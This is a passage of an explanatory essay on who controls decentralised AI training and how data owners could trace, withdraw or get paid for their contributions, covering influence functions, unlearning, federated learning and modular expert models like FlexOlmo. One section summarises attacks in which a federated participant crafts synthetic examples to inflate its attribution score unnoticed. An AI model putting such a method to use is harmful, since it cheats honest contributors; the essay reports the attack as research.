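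Concentration gives governments the same leverage whether or not they use it wisely, which can worry people who distrust them. Hashim welcomed the decision to act but criticised the officials for having no defined standards for judging when a model is safe to release. A company that answers to one government may also have to follow its wishes on matters unrelated to safety, and contributors in other countries would have no say.

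For now, the open training runs are easier to control than their promoters' language suggests. Covenant AI and Pluralis are known companies, and an official who wanted to stop Pluralis-8B could have asked Pluralis to stop issuing credentials and shut down its own stages. Because a company controls each run, contributors have little power over it and regulators would have some. Covenant-72B can no longer be recalled because its weights are public, but the same would be true of any model that a company trained in its own data centre and then published.

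The objection is strongest against a split model with no operator. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their design prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, which rules out some safety evaluations and could help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown. Outside researchers can at least examine published weights, and a company can examine its own model.

Such a model could still stop working if all the machines holding any one of its stages left at once. In the 480-machine example, 15 owners could stop it this way until others replaced them. But the design hides from participants which stage they hold, so the 15 would have trouble finding one another, and the network would have a financial reason to replace them. Correcting the model would be harder than stopping it, because correction would require further training by participants across all the stages.

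Long and colleagues suggest that a varied group of participants should monitor the model's behaviour together, enforce rules on its use and publish regular measurements for outsiders to check. To enforce those rules, the group would need control over who can send requests to the model, and the network would have to decide how to choose and remove the group's members.

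## Whether data owners can trace or withdraw their contribution

A group that governs a model together can still outvote a member whose data helped train it. That member could protect its interests only by tracing how its data affect the model or by withdrawing them. OpenMined argues that the basic training method makes both impossible, whoever runs the model.

### Copying and addition

*AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* attributes data owners' loss of control to two operations, copying and addition, which take control away in different ways. A developer needs a copy of a data set to train on it, and from then on the developer decides what happens to that copy. In *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, Trask, who heads OpenMined, and Strahm argue that copying also lowers the price of data, because anyone who sells a data set sells a copy and so makes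 each buyer a possible competitor. They think this is why most owners keep their data to themselves.

Once changes to a model's weight are added together, the total doesn't show whose data caused them. If one owner's data change a weight by 1 and another's change it by 6, the weight moves by 7, but changes of 2 and 5 would have had the same result. Training adds up such changes from millions of passages over many thousands of steps. OpenMined calculates that the number of routes by which an example could have affected the model grows exponentially with the number of steps, so nobody could follow them all.

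OpenMined's remedy, attribution-based control, would let owners choose which answers their data support and let users choose their sources. A medical student, for example, could ask for an answer that draws only on peer-reviewed journals. OpenMined doubts that this control can be added to an ordinary model after it has been trained. It describes existing methods for tracing or removing data as attempts to recover information "already lost through addition".

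### What a sum hides

Training adds many updates together, and nobody can work out the individual updates from the total alone. But developers can keep their training text, and in an open run they can also keep the updates. Covenant-72B's participants uploaded about 93,000 compressed updates of 2 gigabytes each, which would fit in less than 200 terabytes.

Even a complete record of the updates is not enough to subtract a contributor's influence, because each update depends on the ones before it. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0. Owner A's data pull it towards 10 and owner B's towards 2, and at every step each moves it by a quarter of the remaining distance.

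| Step | Weight before | A's change | B's change | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +2.50 | +0.50 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | +1.75 | −0.25 | 4.50 |

Subtracting A's two changes from 4.50 leaves 0.25, whereas two training steps on B's data alone would have produced 0.875. The results differ because B's second change corrected A's first one, and that correction stays in the weight after A's changes are removed.

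Training the model again without A's data and comparing the two models accurately shows what A contributed, without tracing the exponentially many routes by which the data affected the model. The obstacle is compute, since each repeat of Covenant-72B's training would take another 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Testing 20 large data owners one at a time would take 20 more runs, and testing every passage in the corpus would take more than 500 million. Two runs on identical data also differ slightly by chance, which can hide the effect of a single passage.

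### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate what would happen without a passage, using only the model that already exists. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

where $z$ is a training passage, $z'$ is the answer to be traced, and $L$ is the model's error. Reading from the right, $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient for the training passage, which shows how it pushed the weights. $H$, the Hessian, is a table of the curvature of the error, and its inverse converts that push into a distance, because the weights move further where the error changes gently. Finally, $\nabla L(z')$ gives the effect of that movement on the answer. A large positive score means that the answer would have been less likely without the passage.

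The estimate can be close, as a model with only one number shows. Suppose training sets that number to the average of ten data points, which is 5, and one of the points is 14. Without that point, the average would be exactly 4. The curvature here is 1, so the method divides the difference between 14 and 5 by ten and predicts a fall of 0.9, to 4.1.

The estimate works well in this example because the error is shaped like a bowl and the model sits at the bottom. In a neural network, the error has flat and downward-curving directions, and developers normally stop training before reaching a minimum. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the usual corrections for these problems change what the formula measures, so the score no longer matches the effect of leaving a passage out.

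The formula is also impossible to compute exactly for a large model. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so Covenant-72B's would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries. Researchers therefore approximate the Hessian one layer at a time and compress the gradients. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues developed a more accurate way to apply the Hessian's inverse and found that it can significantly improve attribution.

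The method also needs a gradient for every passage it scores, and computing these for a whole corpus takes about as much arithmetic as training on it once. Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this by scoring samples of five million sentences. *Concept Influence* describes shortcuts that run more than 20 times faster than gradient-based methods and perform about as well. These shortcuts search for the training data behind a general behaviour instead of a particular answer.

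### How well the estimates work

Researchers can properly measure the accuracy of an attribution method only when they know which documents taught the model a fact. To ensure this, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. They asked the model about each fact and checked whether attribution methods ranked the documents that taught that fact above all the others.

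Repeating a fact across many documents made the methods much worse at finding its sources. With one document per fact, the TRAK method found the right document about 90 per cent of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10 per cent of them. The success rate of EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more closely, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. When Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents worded like the questions, TRAK found almost nothing.

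They traced the failure to two habits of these methods. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, but the methods average over all of them. The usual error also plays down the tokens that matter most. If the model gives a token probability $p$, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}, \qquad L_{\text{log-odds}} = -\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A model that has learned a fact well might give the crucial token a probability of 0.99, which makes the token's gradient a hundredth of what it would be with log-odds. Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. The table shows how these changes affected the simplest method, which compares gradients without using the Hessian, in a test with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents added.

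| Error used for the gradients | Tokens counted | Right documents found |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | All | 1% |
| Usual | Top 10 | 30% |
| Log-odds | All | 35% |
| Log-odds | Top 10 | 100% |

The weights and the documents were the same in all four rows, so the link between them had survived training and the earlier methods had missed it. Across several methods and data sets, the two changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. This is strong evidence that training does not destroy the link, at least for distinctive facts that a developer adds in fine-tuning.

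Tracing contributions to pretraining is harder. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. In another study, keyword search was better than influence estimates at finding text that stated a fact. Keyword search also did well in the tests by Yu and colleagues, but it shows only that a document contains the fact, not whether the model learned it there.

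To test directly which training data causes an ability, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence with a certain property from a training corpus, such as sentences with "himself" or "herself". They trained small models with and without those sentences, on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, and then checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences as the source of the related ability. On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always have the property, and the results varied with the property, the size of the model and the method. A data owner could reasonably use such scores to investigate a model, but would have trouble defending them in a dispute over money.

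Some knowledge can't be traced to a particular source. If thousands of pages say that Paris is the capital of France, removing any one of them changes nothing, so a score near zero for each page is correct. The difficult cases lie between common knowledge and facts with a single source. An example is a news story that one newspaper uncovered and 50 others repeated.

### Removing what a model has learned

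Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Retraining without the data does this exactly. Estimating how the weights would have differed without the data, and adjusting them to match, takes less computation but has the same problems as influence functions.

More reliable estimates need many retrained models. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) reports that a 2024 unlearning method required more than 10,000. That is still far fewer than the three million small networks that a well-known attribution study trained on a standard collection of tiny images. Retraining Covenant-72B 10,000 times would take 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly ten times the estimated computation for Grok 4.

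Removing text from the training data also does not always remove an ability it helped to teach. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a study in which researchers removed all phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus. The models still learned to handle such phrases, apparently from related ones. Facts seem easier to remove, since other researchers found that deleting or anonymising mentions of a person or place suppresses what a model learns about them.

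OpenMined's argument is stronger on unlearning than on tracing. Anyone who keeps the training data and can afford to retrain can in principle remove a contribution, so the information is again expensive to recover rather than lost. But an owner who wants to withdraw from a large language model needs the operator to pay for another training run, and no method can remove the contribution from copies of the weights that other people have already downloaded.

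Developers can make data easier to withdraw by planning for it before training. Mitchell et al. (2024), in *Examining Data Compartmentalization for AI Governance*, suggest dividing data into groups by risk, permitted use and expiry date, so that a developer has finer control over each group when training and serving a model.

### Keeping the data at home

Federated learning removes the need to copy the data. A round works like a DiLoCo round, except that each node's data are private. A hospital, for example, trains the current model on its own records and sends back only the change in the weights.

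The method costs some accuracy when the owners' data differ. OpenMined cites a 2018 experiment on recognising handwritten digits in which accuracy fell from 98.69 to 96.29 per cent. The updates can also reveal something about the records behind them, so operators may add differential privacy, which limits how much any one contribution can affect the result. In its simplest form, the guarantee is

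$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S]$$

Here $D$ and $D'$ are two data sets that differ only in one person's or one owner's records, $M$ is the training procedure, and $S$ is any set of possible results. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including the records makes any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. Training programs achieve this by limiting the size of each contribution to the gradient and adding random noise.

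In a 2016 experiment on the same kind of digits, the noise added for differential privacy lowered accuracy from 98.3 to 90 per cent, making errors nearly six times as common. A later design, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines their votes, reached 98.5 per cent, compared with 99.2 without privacy protection. These figures come from tiny networks, so they are a poor guide to how much accuracy a language model would lose.

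Neither technique lets a hospital decide which questions the model answers, because after the last training round the operator holds a single set of weights trained on every hospital's records. A hospital can refuse to join another round, but it can't stop an insurer from using what the model has already learned.

Differential privacy also makes it harder to trace an owner's contribution, because it keeps the model almost the same whether or not that owner took part. This protects people who want to stay unnoticed but doesn't help those who want credit. OpenMined would use differential privacy to separate common knowledge from source-specific knowledge.

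Data owners can control whether their data contributes to an answer only if there is a check each time someone asks a question. OpenMined's *Federating AI with Attribution-Based Control* describes a system in which the user picks the sources and the question goes to each owner's server. That server applies the owner's rules, and may ask a person to review the request or charge a fee, before it releases anything. This works only with models that keep sources separate, such as those that look up documents when a user asks a question, or FlexOlmo, in which data owners train separate experts.

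### Checking scores from outside

Data owners usually have neither the model nor enough chips to analyse it. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, studied five situations in which outsiders lack some of what they need. Their main solution was for the outsider to train a stand-in model on the same data and analyse that instead of the real one.

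Stand-in models worked well when they came from the same family of designs as the real model, even if they differed in size. Those from a randomly chosen family failed, even when trained to imitate the real model's answers. An untrained network still gave informative scores, probably because its design already largely determines which examples resemble one another. Such scores might help an owner estimate a data set's value before training, but they cannot reflect what a particular finished model learned.

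All five situations assume that the outsider has the entire training set. A single hospital in a federated network would have only its own part of the data. Covenant-72B is much easier to examine, since its weights are public and its corpus came mostly from a public collection. If a model stays split among its participants, contributors would have to rely on the network to compute the scores.

If a company pays owners according to their scores, it has a reason to falsify them. Karchmer and colleagues describe a company that computes the scores correctly and then halves them all, which also halves its bill. An owner might test the scores by retraining the model on a few random parts of the data and checking how well the scores predict the results. The halved scores predict worse, but they may still look acceptable to someone who doesn't know how well the correct scores would predict.

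The proposed method measures how far the scores fall short of the best possible ones, without computing the best ones. Ignoring constant factors, a checker who accepts a shortfall of 0.1 in squared error needs about $1/0.1^3 = 1{,}000$ retrained models. A two-message exchange, in which the payer does part of the work and the checker spot-checks it, cuts this to about $1/0.1^2 = 100$. The number of models does not grow with the size of the data set, and the guarantee holds even if the payer has unlimited computing power. But retraining Covenant-72B 100 times would take 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a tenth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4, so for now the method suits only small models.

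### What payment by contribution would need

A payment scheme needs a rule for contributions that overlap. Suppose two owners supply the same fact, which adds 10 to the model's value. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so a rule based on removal pays both zero. The Shapley value, from game theory, instead averages what each owner adds over every order in which the owners could have joined. Whoever joins first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each receives 5.

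Computing exact Shapley values requires a model for every possible combination of owners. *ANML* (Zahn, Beton and Chana, 2026) puts this at about a million models for 20 contributors and 10¹⁵ for 50. The rule also rewards duplication. If one of the two owners registers again under another name and submits the same fact, each of the three registered contributors receives 3.33, so that owner collects 6.67. To prevent this, a network would have to verify who its contributors are, which permissionless runs avoid doing.

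Zahn and colleagues propose giving more weight to verified data and to contributors with a good record. Their weights reduced errors by 33 to 72 per cent compared with methods that use only gradients, but the data sets had at most 32,561 examples. When the reputation scores were random noise, multiplying all the factors together did up to 85 per cent worse than ignoring reputation. Zahn and colleagues acknowledge that their weights measure the quality of a source rather than how much its data mattered to the model, and fair payment would need both.

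Tracing each answer must also take little computation. The best evidence that this is possible comes from image generators. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to reproduce a slower method's rankings of the most influential training pictures. The add-on turns each picture into a list of as few as 768 numbers and looks for similar lists among the training pictures. This takes milliseconds, less time than generating the picture, and 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation per query than the slower method. In retraining experiments on three image collections, the add-on kept most of the slower method's accuracy.

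Nobody has shown that the same approach works for text. A generated picture often resembles a few training pictures, whereas a sentence of advice may draw on thousands of documents. If the approach did work, lists for all 537 million passages of Covenant-72B's corpus would take up only about 1.7 terabytes.

Even if attribution scores took little compute to produce, data owners could still manipulate them. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* presents two ways to do this by altering the data an owner supplies. One relies on knowing what kind of data the model will be used on, and it raised payments by at least 200 per cent in image and text tasks. The other needs only the ability to query the model, and exploits the fact that many attribution methods give unusual examples high scores.

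Data attribution in federated learning is vulnerable too, even though the operator sees only updates. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that a single participant can carry out without access to anyone else's data. The participant notes how the shared model changed in the last round. It then generates a few artificial examples of categories missing from its own data and adjusts them until their gradient has about the same direction and size as that change. It trains on these together with its real examples and sends in the resulting update.

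The update looks normal because it points the same way as everyone else's, and it scores well because it seems to fill a gap. In the experiments, the attacker's score rose consistently, and most of the honest participants lost part of their share. The model's accuracy stayed about the same, so a scheme that paid by score would have given the attacker more money for no benefit. Defences that look for unusual updates did not catch it. Gauntlet might not either, since it pays for updates that lower the loss, and this kind can.

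Trask and Strahm propose charging for each use, as with musicians' royalties. This would avoid some of these problems because an owner's server can count requests without estimating how much each one affected the answer. Owners could still inflate the count by sending requests to their own servers, and they can charge this way only for data that stay outside the shared weights.

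## Models assembled from separately trained parts

A data owner can train a separate part of a model on its own text, and the operator can then join that part to the others. The owner's data does not change any other weights, so the operator can later remove the owner's contribution by removing that part.

### Combining finished models

The simplest way to combine several models is to average their weights, which produces a "model soup". This can work when the models started from the same weights and have not moved far apart, but it can also fail. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) averaged models they had trained at length on different subjects. The result scored 6.5 on a set of tests, compared with 31.3 for an ordinary general-purpose model of the same size.

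In Branch-Train-Merge (2022), as *MixtureKit* (2025) describes it, developers copy a base model several times, train each copy on a different part of the data, and combine the copies' predictions without merging their weights. The drawback is that each answer may require running several complete models. Branch-Train-MiX (BTX), from 2024, puts the trained copies into one mixture of experts and averages the layers that the experts share. It then trains the whole model on all the data, which requires one party to hold everyone's text.

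Some researchers want to develop models the way programmers develop open-source software, where separate teams write the parts and merge them. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) builds on that idea for owners who cannot hand over their data, such as hospitals and banks.

### What an expert does

Each layer of a transformer has two main components. Attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network with several experts and a router. If $x$ is the list of numbers that represents a token, the layer computes

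$$s = W_r\,x, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} p_i\,M_i(x)$$

The router $W_r$ is a table with one row per expert. Multiplying a row by $x$ gives that expert's score, $s_i$, and the second formula turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The layer then runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs, $M_i(x)$, weighted by their shares.

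Developers normally use this design to save computation. The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near-full performance* calls the design standard in models such as DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5.

The developer of these models trains all the experts and the router together on pooled text, with a penalty that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly, so no expert is tied to a particular subject or owner. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) found that the experts in such a model specialise in features such as prepositions and punctuation, so a medical article passes through most of them. When the researchers kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, scores on that subject fell by about 10 percentage points.

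### How FlexOlmo trains the parts

FlexOlmo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities. It gives each data owner one expert in every layer:

1. The developer trains a public model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of general web text and gives every owner a copy.
2. The owner duplicates the feed-forward networks in its copy, so that each layer has two identical experts.
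3. The owner trains one of the two, along with its row in the router, on 50 billion tokens of its own text. The other expert, the attention layers and the rest of the model stay frozen.
4. The owner sends back the trained expert and its row, and keeps the text.
5. The operator puts all the experts into one model and stacks their rows to form the router.

Each owner trains an expert to work alongside the same frozen public expert, which makes the owners' experts more compatible with one another even though the owners never communicate. In an experiment with three owners, the full procedure averaged 46.7 across a range of tests, compared with 38.8 without this coordinated training and 36.9 for the public model alone.

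The assembled router has the form

$$W_r = \begin{bmatrix} r_{\text{pub}} \\ r_1 \\ \vdots \\ r_n \end{bmatrix}, \qquad r_i = \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{d\,\in\,S_i} E(d)$$

where the second formula gives the starting value of owner $i$'s row. $S_i$ is a sample of 1,000 of the owner's documents, and $E$ is an existing program that turns a document into a list of 4,096 numbers. The row therefore starts as the average of the owner's documents, and training then adjusts it.

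Each owner compares its expert only with the public one, so nothing in training determines which of two owners' experts should handle a token. To reduce this problem, Shi and colleagues add a negative number, $b_i$, to each owner's score. The owner's expert is then preferred to the public one only if

$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x$$

This limits each expert to text that closely resembles its owner's. The operator can also tune the router after assembly, using public documents that resemble the private ones. This step raised the average in the three-owner test from 46.7 to 47.8.

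The owners need very little bandwidth, because each sends its weights only once. The full model has 37 billion weights and seven owners, and each owner supplies about 4.3 billion. At 16 bits per weight this is 8.6 gigabytes, which a household connection could upload in about 20 minutes.

An institution could also afford the computation. Ai2 trained the public model on 512 H100 chips in three days. Judging by the number of tokens and weights involved, an owner's share is at most about 8 per cent of that work, or some 15 days on a server with eight H100s. This would cost roughly $4,500 to $9,000 at the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume.

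### Opting out

Suppose a layer has three experts and runs all of them. One is public, one comes from a newspaper and one from a publisher of maths textbooks. A token is represented by the two numbers $x = (1, 2)$, and for simplicity the negative adjustments are zero.

| Expert | Row in the router | Score | Share | Share without the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | (1, 0) | 1 | 24% | 73% |
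| Newspaper | (0, 1) | 2 | 67% | – |
| Maths publisher | (2, −1) | 0 | 9% | 27% |

If the experts' outputs are 4, 10 and 1, the layer produces about 7.7. To remove the newspaper, the operator deletes its expert and its row. The formula then divides the shares between the other two experts, and the layer produces about 3.2. The change is large because the newspaper had a large share for this token. For a token in an equation, its share would probably have been small, and removing it would have changed little.

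Shi and colleagues tested this by removing the news expert from the full model. The model became worse at writing news articles, but its scores on unrelated tasks stayed about the same.

If the operator has not tuned the router, removing the newspaper's expert requires no retraining and leaves exactly the model the operator would have assembled if the newspaper had never taken part. Tuning weakens this guarantee slightly, because it adjusts the router's other rows while the newspaper's expert is present. To make the removal exact, the operator would have to repeat the tuning, which used 5 billion tokens for all the experts together.

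Deleting experts also makes it easier to trace an answer to particular owners. The operator can run the same question with and without an owner's expert and compare the probabilities of the answer. Exact Shapley values for seven owners require all $2^7 = 128$ combinations of experts, but each combination takes one run of an existing model instead of a new training run. Both methods measure only what each owner adds to the public model, so an owner whose facts also appear in the public text would get little credit for them.

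The operator can delete only whole experts. If one patient asks a hospital to withdraw their records, the hospital has to retrain its expert without those records, though it doesn't need to involve anyone else.

### The price of separation

Shi and colleagues compared a smaller version of FlexOlmo with models trained jointly on all the owners' data. The three owners supplied maths, educational text and code. The table shows the average score over eight groups of tests and the scores for maths and programming. Branch-Train-Merge was the best of the older merging methods.

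| Model | Average | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, twice the computation, all the data | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

With the same amount of computation, FlexOlmo scored 1.5 points higher than the jointly trained model. The jointly trained model needed about twice as much computation per token, so it was trained on only about half as much text. The researchers used only 100 questions from each subtask, so chance could explain some of this small lead.

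The last row better shows what owners lose by training separately. With all the data, joint training gained 14.6 points over the public model and FlexOlmo gained 10.9, about three-quarters as much. Shi and colleagues call this shortfall slight, but it was large for programming, where FlexOlmo also scored lower than the code owner's expert did without the other owners' experts (22.4). An operator with enough chips and permission to pool the data would therefore still get a better model by training on all of it together.

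The full version had eight experts, one public and seven from simulated owners, and used four for each token. Shi and colleagues report an average gain of 41 per cent over the public model, but their published averages rise by only 24 per cent in the full version, from 42.4 to 52.4, and by 30 per cent in the smaller one. About half of the full version's gain came from maths and programming, where the public model scored only 8.2 and 1.1. The size of the gain therefore depends a good deal on what the public text left out.

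Shi and colleagues also added maths and code experts to a stronger public model trained on 4 trillion tokens. The combined model averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for Ai2's own OLMo 2 7B, which was trained further from the same starting point with the same training budget. Each answer took 2.5 times as much computation.

### Separate fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

FlexOlmo covers only pretraining. Morrison and colleagues extended the approach to the later stages of training in BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route). They started with a finished 7-billion-weight chat model and trained separate experts for maths, code, tool use and safety. The maths and code experts went through further pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while the tool-use and safety experts went through fine-tuning only.

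They compared BAR with two ways of retraining an ordinary model on all four subjects at once. One repeated only the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the other also repeated the further pretraining.

| Model | Overall | Maths | Code | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 48.9 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 38.7 |
| Retraining, later stages only | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 43.9 |
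| Retraining, with further pretraining | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 43.2 |

BAR finished between the two, but it had the advantage of size, with about 24 billion weights against 7 billion for the retrained models. It also scored 10 points lower on chat than the starting model, about twice the drop of the retrained models. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that BAR adds skills without harming existing ones.

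BAR's clearest benefit is that developers can improve one expert at a time. When Morrison and colleagues replaced the code expert with a better one, the code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9 and no other score moved by more than two points. BAR also reduces the training needed to add subjects. Adding four subjects to an ordinary model one at a time means training on one subject, then two, then three, then four, for ten rounds in all. BAR needs four rounds, plus a brief retraining of the router after each one.

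BAR protects data owners less than FlexOlmo does. Freezing the shared layers, as in FlexOlmo, made some of the later training much less effective. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 with frozen layers and 46.4 when it could also change the layers that read and produce tokens. Morrison and colleagues therefore let the experts change shared layers and averaged the resulting versions, so deleting the maths expert would leave traces of its training in the averages. They also trained the router on 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data from every subject, which somebody has to collect in one place. Neither choice matters to a single company that wants cheaper updates, which is the problem BAR addresses.

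### Modules that form during joint training

FlexOlmo and BAR require somebody to decide in advance which data belong to which expert. EMO, by Wang and colleagues at Ai2 and the University of California, Berkeley, leaves that to training. It relies on the fact that the tokens in one document usually concern the same subject. For each document, the router averages its expert scores over all the tokens and selects a pool of experts, perhaps 32 out of 128. It then sends each token to eight experts from that pool. The pool size varies at random so that the model learns to work with small and large subsets.

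The resulting groups of experts correspond to subjects such as health, American politics and film reviews, although nobody had labelled the text. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens. When they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to each subject, scores fell by about one percentage point. When they kept an eighth, scores fell by about three. The complete model performed almost as well as an ordinary mixture of experts trained on the same text, scoring slightly worse on four of five groups of tests.

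Users whose computers have little memory could load only the part of such a model that they need. Data owners gain less, because all the text has to be in one place for training, and a group of experts for health learns from every source that discusses health. Removing that group would disable much of the model's medical ability, but it would not remove any particular hospital's influence, because the attention layers also learned from that hospital's records.

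Separately trained updates might eventually fit into a model like EMO. In a preliminary test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 32 of its experts separately from the rest, then put them back into the full model. It improved, but did not perform as well as the 32 experts used alone.

### Keeping sources in a database

Retrieval-based models store their source documents separately from the weights. Software cuts the documents into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the lists. When a user asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages with the most similar lists, and adds them to the network's input.

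*AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* cites two such systems from 2022, RETRO and ATLAS, as early evidence that a network can keep general skills in its weights and specific knowledge outside them. RETRO, with 7.5 billion weights, performed as well as GPT-3, which has 175 billion, but RETRO's operator also has to store and search a database.

Retrieval gives owners finer control than FlexOlmo. The operator can delete a single document in moments, remove one patient's records without any training, leave out a source for some users but not others, and record which passages the network received for each answer.

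However, the retrieved passages do not change the network's weights. Retrieval therefore suits facts, such as the dose of a drug, better than skills that take practice. FlexOlmo's maths score rose from 8.1 to 50.7 after an owner trained an expert on maths text, and looking up pages of worked problems would probably not have helped as much. Removing a passage also does not remove what the network learned about the same subject in pretraining, and RETRO and ATLAS still rely on ordinary pretraining on pooled text.

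### Who controls the public model

Owners in FlexOlmo depend on whoever makes the public model. That model was trained on 20 times as much text as each owner supplied, and its maker chose the network design, the tokeniser and the public text. Owners cannot change its frozen layers. If the maker releases a better public model, every owner has to retrain its expert. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in BAR.

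This dependence need not be on a single company. By the usual rule of thumb, training the public model took about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, not much more than the 3.1 × 10²² used to train Pluralis-8B on scattered machines. A group of owners could commission such a run together, though nobody has yet built an open public model and private experts in one project.

### Conditions that the experiments left out

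Shi and colleagues simulated all the data owners themselves. They extracted the news and creative writing from the same web crawl as the public text, and made sure no two data sets overlapped. They chose the Reddit forums partly by searching with questions adapted from MMLU, one of their tests, and had another AI model rewrite the posts as exam questions. Real owners would bring messier data, and many would hold the same facts. If a newspaper removed its expert, the model could still repeat its story using the experts of other owners who had reported it.

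Individuals and small organisations would also have to form groups that shared an expert. Even FlexOlmo's smallest data set, from Reddit, had about 10 billion tokens, and its expert had to train on them five times. If a thousand owners each added an expert of the size used in FlexOlmo, the model would grow by 4.3 trillion weights.

With more owners, the router would also have more experts to choose between. *DistMoE* (Singha, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) found that experts trained by FlexOlmo's method still drift away from the public expert, so scores from different owners are not on the same scale. Its remedy, designed for models that handle both images and text, adds a step in which each owner adjusts its expert's outputs to differ from the public expert's by a standard amount. Owners can do this without seeing one another's data.

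Sending an expert trained on private text, instead of the text itself, does not guarantee privacy. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 maths documents and counted how many documents each model reproduced almost exactly in ten attempts. The public model, which had never seen the documents, reproduced 0.1 per cent, FlexOlmo 0.7 per cent, and an ordinary model trained on the maths text 1.6 per cent. Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for sensitive records.

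*MetaMoE* (2026) points to the router as another leak, because each owner's row starts as the average of that owner's documents. If there are few documents, one unusual record could shift the average noticeably. The paper proposes mixing public documents into the average. It somewhat overstates the risk, since owners adjust the row during training before they share it.

### Enforcing an opt-out

Whoever runs the model can easily remove an expert, but an owner cannot force them to do it. Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, says in an August newsletter (Ai2, 2025) that an owner could opt out "without any major damage at inference time", meaning when the model answers questions. This fairly describes how the model performs afterwards, but an operator, or anyone else with a copy of the weights, could still keep the expert switched on. OpenMined's paper acknowledges this limit even for models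 that keep their sources separate.

The same switch can serve the developer instead of the contributor. AE Studio (2026), a company that worked with Anthropic on a training method called GRAM, describes confining dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, to modules that the developer deletes before publishing a model. Deletion is secure in this case because the developer never releases the module. Data owners would need a similar arrangement in which they never hand over the expert in a usable form.

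An owner could enforce its own opt-out by keeping its expert on its own server. But FlexOlmo has experts in all 32 layers, so each token could need 32 exchanges with that server. At 20 milliseconds per round trip, this would add 0.64 seconds per token, or more than five minutes for a 500-token answer. Branch-Train-Merge would need only one exchange per token, because it combines the predictions of complete models. In the test with all seven owners, it achieved about half of FlexOlmo's gain over the public model. Owners may therefore have to choose between a better model and an opt-out they can enforce themselves, unless they trust a contract or a sealed chip to enforce it.

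### What remains of the basic method

FlexOlmo still uses gradient descent and next-token prediction, and BAR still uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with some changes to the procedure. Both systems combine the owners' contributions only when the model answers a question, by taking a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, rather than fitting one set of weights to everyone's data. The operator can leave any expert out of the sum.

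The public model is an exception, since Ai2 trained it in the usual way on pooled text. It accounts for 1 trillion of the roughly 1.35 trillion tokens used to train the full version of FlexOlmo, so about three-quarters of the training followed the basic method unchanged.
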